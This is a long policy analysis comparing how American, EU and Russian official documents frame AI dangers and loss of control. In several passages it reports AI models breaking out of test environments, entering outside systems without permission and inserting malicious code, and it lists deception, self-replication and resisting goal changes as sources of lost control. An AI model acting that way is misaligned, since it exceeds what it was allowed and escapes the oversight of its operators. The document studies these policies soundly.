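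The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a secret test of their skill at cyberattacks. A model would not qualify for being exceptionally good at designing biological viruses or deceiving its developers. Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they offer the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The scheme is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing.

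The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into a computer. Weeks later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test without being told to. Prosecutors applying the order to such a break-in would have no obvious defendant unless they treated the developer as the user.

Trump replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum in the same month. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the new directive says the old one burdened the government with "ideological mandates" and left it dependent on single suppliers. Under the new directive, companies and other bodies need prior approval to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces rely on. This rule reflects a concern about losing control of AI to a supplier, rather than to the AI itself, and the same concern appears in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

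The table applies the five comparison questions to three presidential texts.

| | Order 14110 (October 2023) | Action Plan (July 2025) | Order 14409 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the danger? | Weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade human control, as well as fraud, bias and job losses | Losing the race; attacks and weapons made with AI; unpredictable models | Cyberattacks that use AI; theft of American technology |
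| Who or what causes it? | Irresponsible developers and users, and the models' own abilities | Regulators at home, China and malicious users | Foreign adversaries and criminals |
| What must be protected? | National security, public health, workers, consumers and civil rights | American dominance, workers and free speech | Government and private networks, intellectual property and American dominance |
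| What is the remedy? | Compulsory reports on training and safety tests | Less regulation, faster construction, and tests run with developers | Better cyber defence, voluntary early access and prosecutions |
| How binding is it? | It bound agencies and, through an existing law, companies, until January 2025 | It recommends actions to agencies | It binds agencies; companies may decline |
| V-Dem class that year | Liberal democracy | Electoral democracy (uncertain) | Not yet rated |

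Trump's texts kept the warnings about weapons and cyberattacks, at least until the narrower order of 2026, but dropped the warning that AI could evade human control. The other large change concerns companies, which Biden's order treated as a possible source of danger and Trump's texts treat mainly as partners and potential victims of theft. The timing makes these changes hard to explain simply by regime type. V-Dem lowered its classification of the US regime in 2025, but the framing had already changed in Trump's first week in office, as the result of an election.

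### From "artificial" to "super"

On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that American documents would say "super intelligence" from then on. In the same speech, he promised to encourage the technology and rejected global control of it. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He had complained about the word as early as July 2025, at the summit where he presented the Action Plan, according to TweakTown's *President Trump wants to rename 'Artificial Intelligence' to something else*.

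A week later he made the name official in an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs agencies to use the new term in letters, reports, websites and other documents that are not laws. It justifies the change on the grounds that today's systems "increasingly amplify human ingenuity". This justification presents AI as a tool that helps people and does not suggest that it might outwit them.

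The order then defines Super Intelligence as whatever an existing law counts as artificial intelligence. That law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), so it includes spam filters. The definition also assumes that people set the objectives, so it poorly fits the danger that "superintelligence" used to suggest, a system that pursues goals nobody gave it. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The deadline fell on 28 November.

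The executive branch now has no official name for what "superintelligence" used to mean, AI that surpasses people in every field. An official who wants to warn the president about such AI has to describe it at length or risk sounding as if the subject were chatbots. Whether or not Trump intended this, the new meaning makes "ban superintelligence", a slogan of the people who most fear such AI, sound like a demand to ban all AI.

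### Trump on the dangers

Trump's remarks about the dangers of AI in autumn 2026 were mostly attacks on people who had warned of them. On the second weekend of September, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed a way of pacing it, and Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Trump replied on social media that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. In the rest of the post, quoted in The New Daily's *Trump* (2026), he wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

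American law punishes hacking, fraud and the making of biological weapons, whoever commits them and whatever tool they use. But criminal law works by deterring people or catching them afterwards, so it does little to prevent accidents and could do nothing after one that killed everyone.

On 21 September, Trump dismissed the idea of robots attacking people, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). The next day he told the UN that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". Stan notes that the speech came days after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had told senators that Congress had about a year to act. In terms of securitisation theory, Trump does treat AI as a matter of national survival, but the threat he sees is defeat by China. Truthdig's opinion article *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once American primacy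 counts as national security, a proposal to slow down looks like a danger in itself.

His actions that month fitted this less neatly. On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue with China on the "risks and benefits" of the technology, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports. Four days later, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies should set up four layers of control:

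1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways".
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
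4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The words about unintended access are the clearest statement in a document signed by Trump that an AI system may itself be a source of danger. This framing disappeared from presidential texts in January 2025 and returned twenty months later, after companies had reported real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

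The accord has no legal force and ranks below an executive order, since even its signatories can ignore it without penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution, and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". According to the accord's text, laws might eventually make sense.

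Trump's tone softened slightly by December. On 4 December he again preferred the word "super" to "artificial", but added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care. He was now attributing the danger to the technology's power, whereas in the September posts he had blamed a conspiracy, but one offhand remark is not enough to show that he has changed his mind. Giella, who quotes the remark, mentions no policy that followed from it.

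### What the agencies pursue

In October, Trump created a White House "Super Intelligence Force" on AI. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. Trump said it would consult consumer groups, religious organisations and companies (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Fortune, 2026). The choice of leaders suggests that he sees AI as a problem of foreign threats and consumer protection, since a government mainly afraid of losing control of AI would probably have put a scientist in charge.

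The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in November. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that it coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and serves as the department's link to Clayton's group. *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026) quotes its purpose as keeping the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". This frames the danger as people misusing AI rather than AI acting on its own.

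On 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies that develop, deploy or use AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department declines to act as a "general regulator" in the nine-page memo but draws on the September accord. Companies should have rigorous controls to make sure that their systems work as planned, and should find and fix problems quickly. A voluntary promise may therefore acquire some legal weight, since prosecutors could be less lenient after a crime if the company had ignored it. However, the memo is about crimes, and a model could become uncontrollable without anyone committing one.

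The federal government has not even adopted the new term "Super Intelligence" consistently. Trump wrote in October that anyone who still said "AI" was "THE ENEMY!", but Scribner (2026), in *Trump*, found the White House still using it. Giella found both terms on the same State Department page, and "AI" in the names of half the projects on an Energy Department list of "Super Intelligence" awards. Searching American documents for only one of the terms will therefore miss much of the relevant material.

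### Sacks and "regulatory capture"

David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, has made the administration's main argument against the warnings. In August 2025 he wrote that the "doomer" story had proved wrong. In that story, one leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and become a godlike superintelligence. Sacks argued that the best models were instead staying close in ability. This was a fair observation about competition, but it is weak evidence about whether AI can be controlled, because several companies could reach an uncontrollable system at about the same time.

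Sacks also questions Anthropic's motives. In October 2025, he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to their own advantage, for instance through rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Sacks repeated the charge a year later against a plan that Amodei had published in November 2026, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, government evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. It also called for companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help to build the next one.

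Sacks has a point about costs. Audits and outside tests take a larger share of a small company's budget, and established firms in many industries have welcomed rules that kept newcomers out. But a company can profit from a necessary rule, so the charge doesn't show that the danger is unreal. Amodei's plan would also let officials stop Anthropic's own training, which would be an odd proposal if he wanted only profit. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, gives much the same warning and has no company to protect.

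The accord is open to the same criticism. Six dominant companies agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards without a regulator present. According to Basu, Sacks praised the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

### What Congress proposes

Congress has never passed a law on superintelligence, so evidence of its views has to come from bills, individual members and the bodies that advise it. Their views vary more widely than those within the executive branch.

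The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a body appointed by the leaders of both parties. The first recommendation in its November 2024 report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to general AI. The commission defined this as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence. It proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top military priority for their supplies. The commission saw the danger as China building such a system first, and neither proposal addressed how to control one.

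Trump borrowed the comparison a year later in *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that describes "a race for global technology dominance" and likens the effort to the Manhattan Project. The White House has adopted the commission's rhetoric but not its goal, as the order sets up a much more modest programme to apply AI to scientific research.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed nearly the reverse. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act they introduced would have the Energy Department test advanced systems before deployment. The bill's definition of loss of control covers a system that breaks its operators' rules, pursues goals they did not intend, or subverts attempts to oversee it or shut it down. This is far more precise than the phrase in Biden's order, and it makes clear that the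 AI system itself is what evades control.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three larger proposals, which the newsletter Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They are therefore based on the assumption, missing from Executive Order 14409, that a model can be too dangerous no matter who uses it. Their remedies suggest that their sponsors expect the danger to appear in different places.

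- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is the least specific. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would presumably have to decide case by case what makes a model dangerous.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, would require official approval before the release of an advanced model. This suits misuse, where the danger begins once outsiders can reach the model. It suits loss of control less well. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and a check at release would have come too late to prevent it.
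- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to naming the machine as the cause. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which would fill the gap that the June order leaves. It would also put government evaluators inside companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A speed limit makes sense mainly if one expects rapid or self-reinforcing progress. Most of these measures would take 18 months to begin, which is slow for that danger.

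Several of these ideas also appear in Amodei's plan, so Sacks's charge of regulatory capture applies to the draft too. The liability clause is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because the largest developers would have the most to lose from it.

Senator Bernie Sanders goes further than any of the three. According to Giella, in early December he declared AI a national emergency and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. This is the language of securitisation, used this time by a critic of the government. His declaration was rhetorical, since the legal power to declare an emergency belongs to the president.

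Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence". If Lieu is right, a bill and a presidential order could soon use "super intelligence" to mean different things. Democrats take control of both houses in January, which makes a strong AI law much more likely, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026). The law would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto.

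## How does the European Union write loss of control into law?

The proposals now in Congress would give American officials powers similar to some that the EU wrote into law in 2024. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce "systemic risks". But most of the Act concerns more ordinary harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and it mentions only once, in a recital, that models might escape human intentions. A voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 covers that risk in more detail.

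### Systemic risk and the training threshold

Under Article 3, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It must also affect the EU market significantly, either because so many people use the model or because it could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced" models.

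*Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the best on record. This standard is relative, so it rises with every new leading model.

Because capability is hard to measure, lawmakers added a numerical threshold. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. That is a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's 2023 order. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model after considering, among other things, its autonomy, its access to tools and its number of users. Lawmakers expected the threshold to become outdated, so they called in *Recital 111* for officials to adjust it as algorithms and hardware improve, and to supplement it with tests of ability.

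### What recital 110 contains

The European Commission's *Recital 110*, the official online text, begins with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes, and links these risks to a model's capabilities, reach and autonomy. It then lists dangers that "international approaches" have identified. The first entry covers both intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The list continues with weapons, cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also includes discrimination, disinformation and a possible chain reaction.

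Hardly any of this wording originated with the EU. The phrase about control comes word for word from the Bletchley Declaration. Most of the rest, including self-replication and the chain reaction, comes from a code of conduct that the G7 group of rich democracies published two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The EU made this diplomatic language part of a statute, including the phrase about control, which China had already accepted.

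The recital's worst case is a chain reaction affecting "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". Unlike China's Framework 2.0 and the *Qiushi* article, the recital does not mention human survival. The duty itself is in Article 55, which requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not list those risks. A court or regulator would therefore need the recital to establish that loss of control is one of them.

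### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies may sign it or show in another way that they obey the Act. A company that refuses to sign still has duties under the Act, so the Code ranks below a law but above an ordinary voluntary promise.

The chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

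- **Weapons.** The model helps people to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence.** The model makes serious attacks on computer systems easier or larger.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

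The drafters listed several possible sources of loss of control, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking and the autonomous improvement of AI, which covers recursive self-improvement. None requires a malicious user. China's Framework 1.0 has a similar list. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the drafters' working group on technical measures against systemic risk, also helped to found the dialogues with Chinese scientists.

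### One model, from notification to release

Suppose a company that has signed the Code plans to train a model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, two to process the text and four to correct the parameters. The total is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 3 × 10^25 operations, which is three times the EU's threshold but less than a third of Biden's.

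1. **Notification.** The company must tell the AI Office within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. *Recital 112* points out that developers allocate computing power well in advance, so the notice can arrive before the model exists.
2. **A framework.** Within four weeks of the notice, the company completes a document that sets out how it will assess risks and which levels of risk it will accept.
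3. **Scenarios.** For loss of control, its staff might describe how the model could copy itself to rented servers, and which abilities it would need to do so.
4. **Tests.** They check whether the model has those abilities and whether it tends to deceive its testers. *Recital 114* calls for such evaluations "in particular prior to" the model's first release, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Outside evaluators must usually take part, although the Code allows exceptions, for instance if the company can find nobody qualified.
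5. **A decision.** The company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with the limits in its framework. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards and test again, or keep the model off the market.
6. **A report.** Before release, it sends the AI Office a report with its evidence and its reasons for going ahead.
7. **Monitoring.** After release, it keeps watching for new dangers. If someone steals the model's parameters, or the model itself copies them out, the company has five days to report the breach.

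Each company sets its own limits for the fifth step. The Code requires measurable levels and a margin for error, but it does not set a maximum acceptable probability that people will lose control. Two signatories could reach opposite decisions about the same model and both comply, as long as the AI Office accepted their reasoning.

### A small part of a long law

In the Act's first article, lawmakers promised a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. They mainly regulated particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, decides on welfare benefits or controls medical devices. They also banned a few practices outright, including some by governments. General-purpose models have one of the Act's thirteen chapters and an even smaller share of the articles in the 2024 text.

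| Subject | Articles | Number out of 113 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses | 6 to 49 | 44 |
| General-purpose models, all duties | 51 to 56 | 6 |
| Of these, specifically on systemic risk | 51, 52 and 55 | 3 |
| Models that depart from human intent or copy themselves | None (recital 110 only) | 0 |

Counting articles is a crude measure, for the reason Entman gave about counting words, and this count leaves out seven articles on supervising general-purpose models and one on fines, which can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Yet the imbalance is too large to be an accident of drafting. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the rules for general-purpose models were a late addition to a law about products.

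Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, override its output and stop it, for example with a button. This would protect a job applicant from an unfair score, but Article 14 does not address a system that might resist being stopped.

### The State of the Union speech of September 2026

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has described AI differently from year to year. In her 2023 State of the Union speech to the European Parliament, she quoted a warning from scientists and company leaders that AI could cause human extinction. At the Paris summit in February 2025, she talked mainly about investment and defended the Act by saying that AI "needs the confidence of people and has to be safe", as Fortune (2025) reports. That September, she opened her *State of the Union 2025 Address* (2025) with "Europe is in a fight" and presented European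 AI as essential to the continent's independence.

Von der Leyen returned to the dangers of AI in her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes her warning that advanced models could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible". She mentioned AI agents that had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code, and said that self-improving models posed growing dangers. She said the heads of the leading companies were themselves calling for a slowdown on "self-recursive models", by which she evidently meant recursive self-improvement. She concluded that if the developers were clear, "then we should be too".

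Von der Leyen proposed mild remedies, starting with a meeting on how the EU could support the industry's efforts to "pace the frontier". "I will invite the main frontier labs for a discussion," she told the members, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). She also proposed working with Canada, Britain and other partners on testing models and giving early warning of danger. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, notes that she gave no date for the meeting and that the EU already had enforcement powers over the same companies' models.

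The rest of the passage on AI was about using it. Rudl (2026), in *Wir wollen Künstliche Intelligenz* ("We Want Artificial Intelligence"), quotes her as wanting AI that creates more value at lower cost and, above all, leaves people in control. She wanted it in factories, hospitals, farming, energy grids and defence. She also said that Europe could get the most value from frontier technology without developing it. Soares and Jahangir call this a major shift from 2025.

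Sovereignty still framed the speech as a whole. Near the start of *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026), von der Leyen said that "only Europe can provide true sovereignty to Europeans". The threats she listed there included war, industrial competition, attacks on democracy and the pace of technological change, but not AI escaping control. Bloj (2026) published the speech in French with the sentence on sovereignty as its title, while Stanciuc's headline was about the slowdown. The Commission's accompanying booklet, whose introduction is titled "Delivering Europe's independence", lists AI among the industries that Europe should lead.

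The speech moved the EU's framing of AI towards catastrophe, but independence remained the larger theme. The shift may not last. Three weeks before the speech, von der Leyen told French business leaders that AI was "an economic and technological battle", as The National (2026) reports. In the speech, she borrowed the central phrase of Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier, which had appeared four days earlier, on 12 September. In Dublin on 13 November, she asked for faster use of AI together with efforts to limit the risks, according to the Greek news site Newpost (2026). The Commission's summary of the speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), connects the two aims: "Without addressing these risks, we will never be able to unlock AI's possibilities." That sentence makes safety a condition for adopting AI, much as Biden's 2024 memorandum did.

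The EU also uses "control" in a second sense. The Commission reports that the AI Office asked experts how to strengthen Europe's ability to "access, choose, control and benefit from" any frontier model. Here the worry is about suppliers, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, though the EU is concerned with foreign ones.

### Too much about speculative risks, or too little?

Some critics think the EU gives speculative dangers too much weight. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that it went far beyond the Act. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that a draft of the Code made it voluntary to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Discrimination is still not one of the four compulsory risks, although recital 110 names it. Rudl reports a broader suspicion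 that apocalyptic forecasts from the companies selling the technology are hard to tell apart from publicity. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute told Soares and Jahangir that she was "not thrilled" to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale".

The Code's drafters can reply that, by law, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a small, old model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a new one. The Act deals with that harm in its chapter on high-risk uses. This reply became weaker in July 2026, when an amendment postponed the high-risk duties until at least December 2027. The objection that loss of control is speculative also became weaker that month, because OpenAI's models broke out of a test. Extinction is still speculative, but the Code calls for tests of specific abilities, which companies can run without agreeing on whether loss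 of control would end in extinction.

Other critics think the EU does too little about these dangers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels lacks clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. He also sees no credible plan for a system that its developer cannot show to be under human control. Article 93 partly addresses these concerns by letting the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Code adds outside evaluators. But much of Uuk's criticism still applies because of the exceptions and self-chosen limits, and neither the Act nor the Code names an ability that no model may have.

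Another gap is that the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A company could therefore use a dangerous model only in its own laboratory, perhaps to build the next one, and argue that most of the duties do not apply. Recital 110 lists the risk of models training other models, but a developer would probably use a model this way long before selling it.

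Enforcing even the existing duties requires people who understand the newest models. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, warned that frontier AI expertise, including the ability to evaluate systems, builds on itself. If she is right, von der Leyen's plan to profit from models that others build would weaken safety oversight, because the AI Office would have to judge American companies' reports with less experience than the people who wrote them.

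## What do Russian official documents say about "strong" AI?

Russia's national strategy lists strong AI, the Russian term for general AI, as a goal for researchers, with one vague clause about what might go wrong. The clearest Russian warning about AI that improves itself is in a voluntary code of ethics. Von der Leyen hopes Europe can profit from frontier models that others build, but Russian President Vladimir Putin treats such reliance as the main danger. He warns that foreigners could switch off Russian systems and that foreign models could change what Russians believe.

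### A goal for researchers

Putin approved the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence on 10 October 2019, in the Kremlin's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), usually known as Decree 490. The strategy contrasts "weak" AI, which can solve only narrow problems, with strong AI, which could think "like a person", interact with others, handle many kinds of problem and adapt to changing conditions. It describes creating strong AI as a complex problem that would need the social sciences and humanities as well as engineering.

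Official Russian policy says that basic research "must be aimed" at results that include strong AI, and that the state should support this work until Russia leads in the most advanced methods. The research priorities include simulating the collective decisions of a bee swarm or an ant hill, building algorithms that teach themselves and adapt to new objectives, and finding ways for AI to break a hard task into parts without help.

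The Russian strategy lists "automatic machine learning", in which software takes over part of the work of designing and tuning models, among the methods that might lead to strong AI. This technique is related to recursive self-improvement but more limited. The EU's Code of Practice treats the autonomous improvement of AI as a possible source of lost control, while the Russian strategy presents automatic machine learning only as a promising technique.

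The warning about strong AI, which takes up half a sentence, is that creating it may bring "negative consequences caused by the social and technological changes" that accompany AI. These consequences aren't attributed to a machine or a malicious user, and they could mean unemployment as easily as catastrophe. Unemployment is more likely, since the strategy's first principle protects human rights "including the right to work" and promises people new skills for a digital economy.

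The document's passage on neural networks shows little concern about loss of control, which usually means that people can no longer override an AI system. It describes neural networks as extremely hard to interpret, as the Trump administration's Action Plan did six years later. In the Russian original, it says that a person may therefore doubt a network's results and *otmenit'* (cancel or override) them. The document counts the resulting lack of trust as an obstacle to AI's development.

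The strategy sets some limits on AI. Its principle of *bezopasnost*, which means both "safety" and "security", forbids using AI to harm people intentionally and calls for preventing and minimising the risk of negative consequences. Officials may delegate decisions to AI, but not those that could infringe people's rights, and not state functions that protect the public and the nation. That last exception could matter a good deal in a catastrophe, though the strategy lists it among ways to make testing and adoption easier. The strategy also warns that "excessive regulation" could significantly slow progress.

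### The 2024 amendments and "unfriendly countries"

Putin amended Russia's 2019 national AI strategy by Decree 124 on 15 February 2024, with immediate effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amendments to the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*. DataGuidance's *Russia*, a summary for lawyers, reports that the amendments include a formal definition of strong AI, as well as definitions of large generative models and other terms missing from the 2019 version.

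The new definition describes a type of AI that can perform various tasks, interact with people and adapt to changing conditions without human participation. It no longer mentions thinking "like a person" and adds independence from people. A safety researcher would see that independence as a source of hazards, but the decree treats it only as part of what makes the AI strong.

Decree 124 also added principles that sound closer to the European approach: respect for human autonomy and free will, responsibility, expert assessment, and rules proportionate to risk. These could support controls on dangerous models, but they neither require models to pass a test nor ban any capability.

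The amendments are much more definite about other governments. According to a passage quoted by TASS, the state news agency, "unilateral restrictive measures introduced by unfriendly countries" and other market changes in 2022 and 2023 created new challenges for Russia. "Unfriendly" is an official category for states that have sanctioned Russia, including the United States and every member of the EU. The decree accuses such countries of unfair competition and of restricting access to AI.

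The 2019 strategy blamed "the few leading participants" in the world market, meaning companies, for building barriers against competitors. The 2024 revision, which followed the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the resulting sanctions, blamed states. The proposed remedy, technological sovereignty, was already in the 2019 text, which defined it as the necessary level of self-sufficiency in AI, achieved mainly by using Russian technology.

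The decree also aims for at least 80% of citizens to trust AI by 2030, up from 55% in 2022. It provides for "trusted" AI in public bodies, but setting a target for trust treats doubt as a problem to be solved, and some doubts about AI are well founded. Russians still seem to have doubts. In a poll reported by Lenta.ru's *Путин предупредил о связанных с искусственным интеллектом рисках* (2026) ("Putin Warns of Risks Connected with AI"), 80% said AI should help people in important matters, such as medicine or finance, and not decide for them.

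### Putin before 2026

Putin's best-known remark on AI was to students in September 2017, when he said that whoever led in the field would rule the world. He has since talked more about foreign dominance of Russia. In November 2023 he objected to a Western monopoly on AI and said that some Western search systems and models ignored or "cancelled" Russian language and culture, according to Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023). GZERO Media quotes him calling the "monopolistic dominance" of such technology in Russia unacceptable.

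Putin came closest to the catastrophic framing in an interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson, a week before he signed Decree 124. He compared AI and genetics with nuclear weapons, saying that the nuclear powers began to negotiate once they understood that careless use could wipe out humanity. He said nobody could stop AI research, but states would agree on rules once people recognised the threat from AI's uncontrolled development. By "uncontrolled" he seems to have meant research without limits, rather than a machine that resists its operators. Still, he was describing a danger to all of humanity and expected a treaty, and the decree includes none of this.

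By November 2025 Putin had returned to the subject of sovereignty. TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies* quotes him as saying that generative models can influence people's worldviews and shape "the semantic space of entire countries and, ultimately, humanity as a whole". This treats humanity as an audience for propaganda. TASS's *Putin does not use AI in his daily routine* reports that his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said afterwards that Putin does not use AI in his own work. It adds that Putin had cautioned against using it excessively in education.

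Official demands for self-sufficiency have also become stricter. The 2019 strategy encouraged Russian programmers to join international projects and write open-source AI libraries for the whole world. At a Kremlin meeting on 10 April 2026, Putin asked for the "most sovereign" products possible, trained from start to finish without regard to foreign algorithm libraries, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026). The meeting was mainly about how to connect AI with national defence.

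### The speech of 26 November 2026

Putin gave his fullest recent account of AI's dangers at AI Journey, an annual conference in Moscow run by Sber, the state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat models. He began with AI's growing autonomy, which alarms many safety researchers. "Artificial intelligence has reached a qualitatively different level of autonomy," he said, as quoted in Russian in RIA Novosti's *ИИ вышел на качественно иной уровень автономности* (2026). Models that until recently only answered questions now control AI agents, which plan their work, access other devices, and check and correct their own mistakes.

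A writer in *Qiushi* had used similar observations ten days earlier to argue that AI might escape its constraints. Putin instead concluded that the agents do all this to achieve a goal set by a human, and he called them tools. On safety, which "everyone is talking about", he said that growing autonomy could make AI an even more powerful tool in human hands, for creation or for harm, including in military matters. He didn't mention the possibility that humans could lose control of it.

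Putin's word in this sentence was *orudie*, which means a tool or instrument. RIA Novosti quoted it correctly but used *oruzhie*, "weapon", in the headline, and *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), an English report by the state outlet Sputnik, also used "weapon". Someone who read only the English report would think Putin was more alarmed than he was.

His more vivid warnings concerned foreigners:

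- **The button.** Russia must not end up in a position where someone abroad "presses a button" and everything stops working. *Kommersant*'s *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России* (2026) ("Putin: AI Must Not Be Used Against Russia") adds that he considered it no less dangerous if outsiders used a program covertly for their own ends. He reminded the audience that Russia's foreign "partners" had once simply left, and businesses had been stuck.
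- **Foreign values.** A model trained on them "imperceptibly prompts these very values" to millions of people and shapes how they think. He asked scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material so that Russian models could learn Russian values.
- **Attacks.** He noted a serious rise in incidents involving AI around the world and called for strong defences against cyberattacks that use it, according to Haberler's *Putin, Moskova'da AI sahipliğinin dünyaya hükmetmeyi garantilemediğini söyledi* (2026).

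The first fear is reasonable. Foreign software companies did leave Russia in 2022, and a supplier that hosts a model on its own servers can cut off a customer within minutes. The Pentagon has the same worry about its own suppliers. The argument about values also has some merit, since a model's answers depend on its training. But Putin's solution would give the Russian state the same influence he objects to foreigners having, and Russians would be just as unlikely to notice it.

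Other dangers he listed were domestic and fairly small. According to the magazine *Profil* (2026), he mentioned employees who use AI at work without their employer's knowledge. Life.ru (2026) reports that he told young developers not to rely on ready answers instead of learning. He also doubted that the most expensive models would pay for themselves and warned of losses for the banks that finance them.

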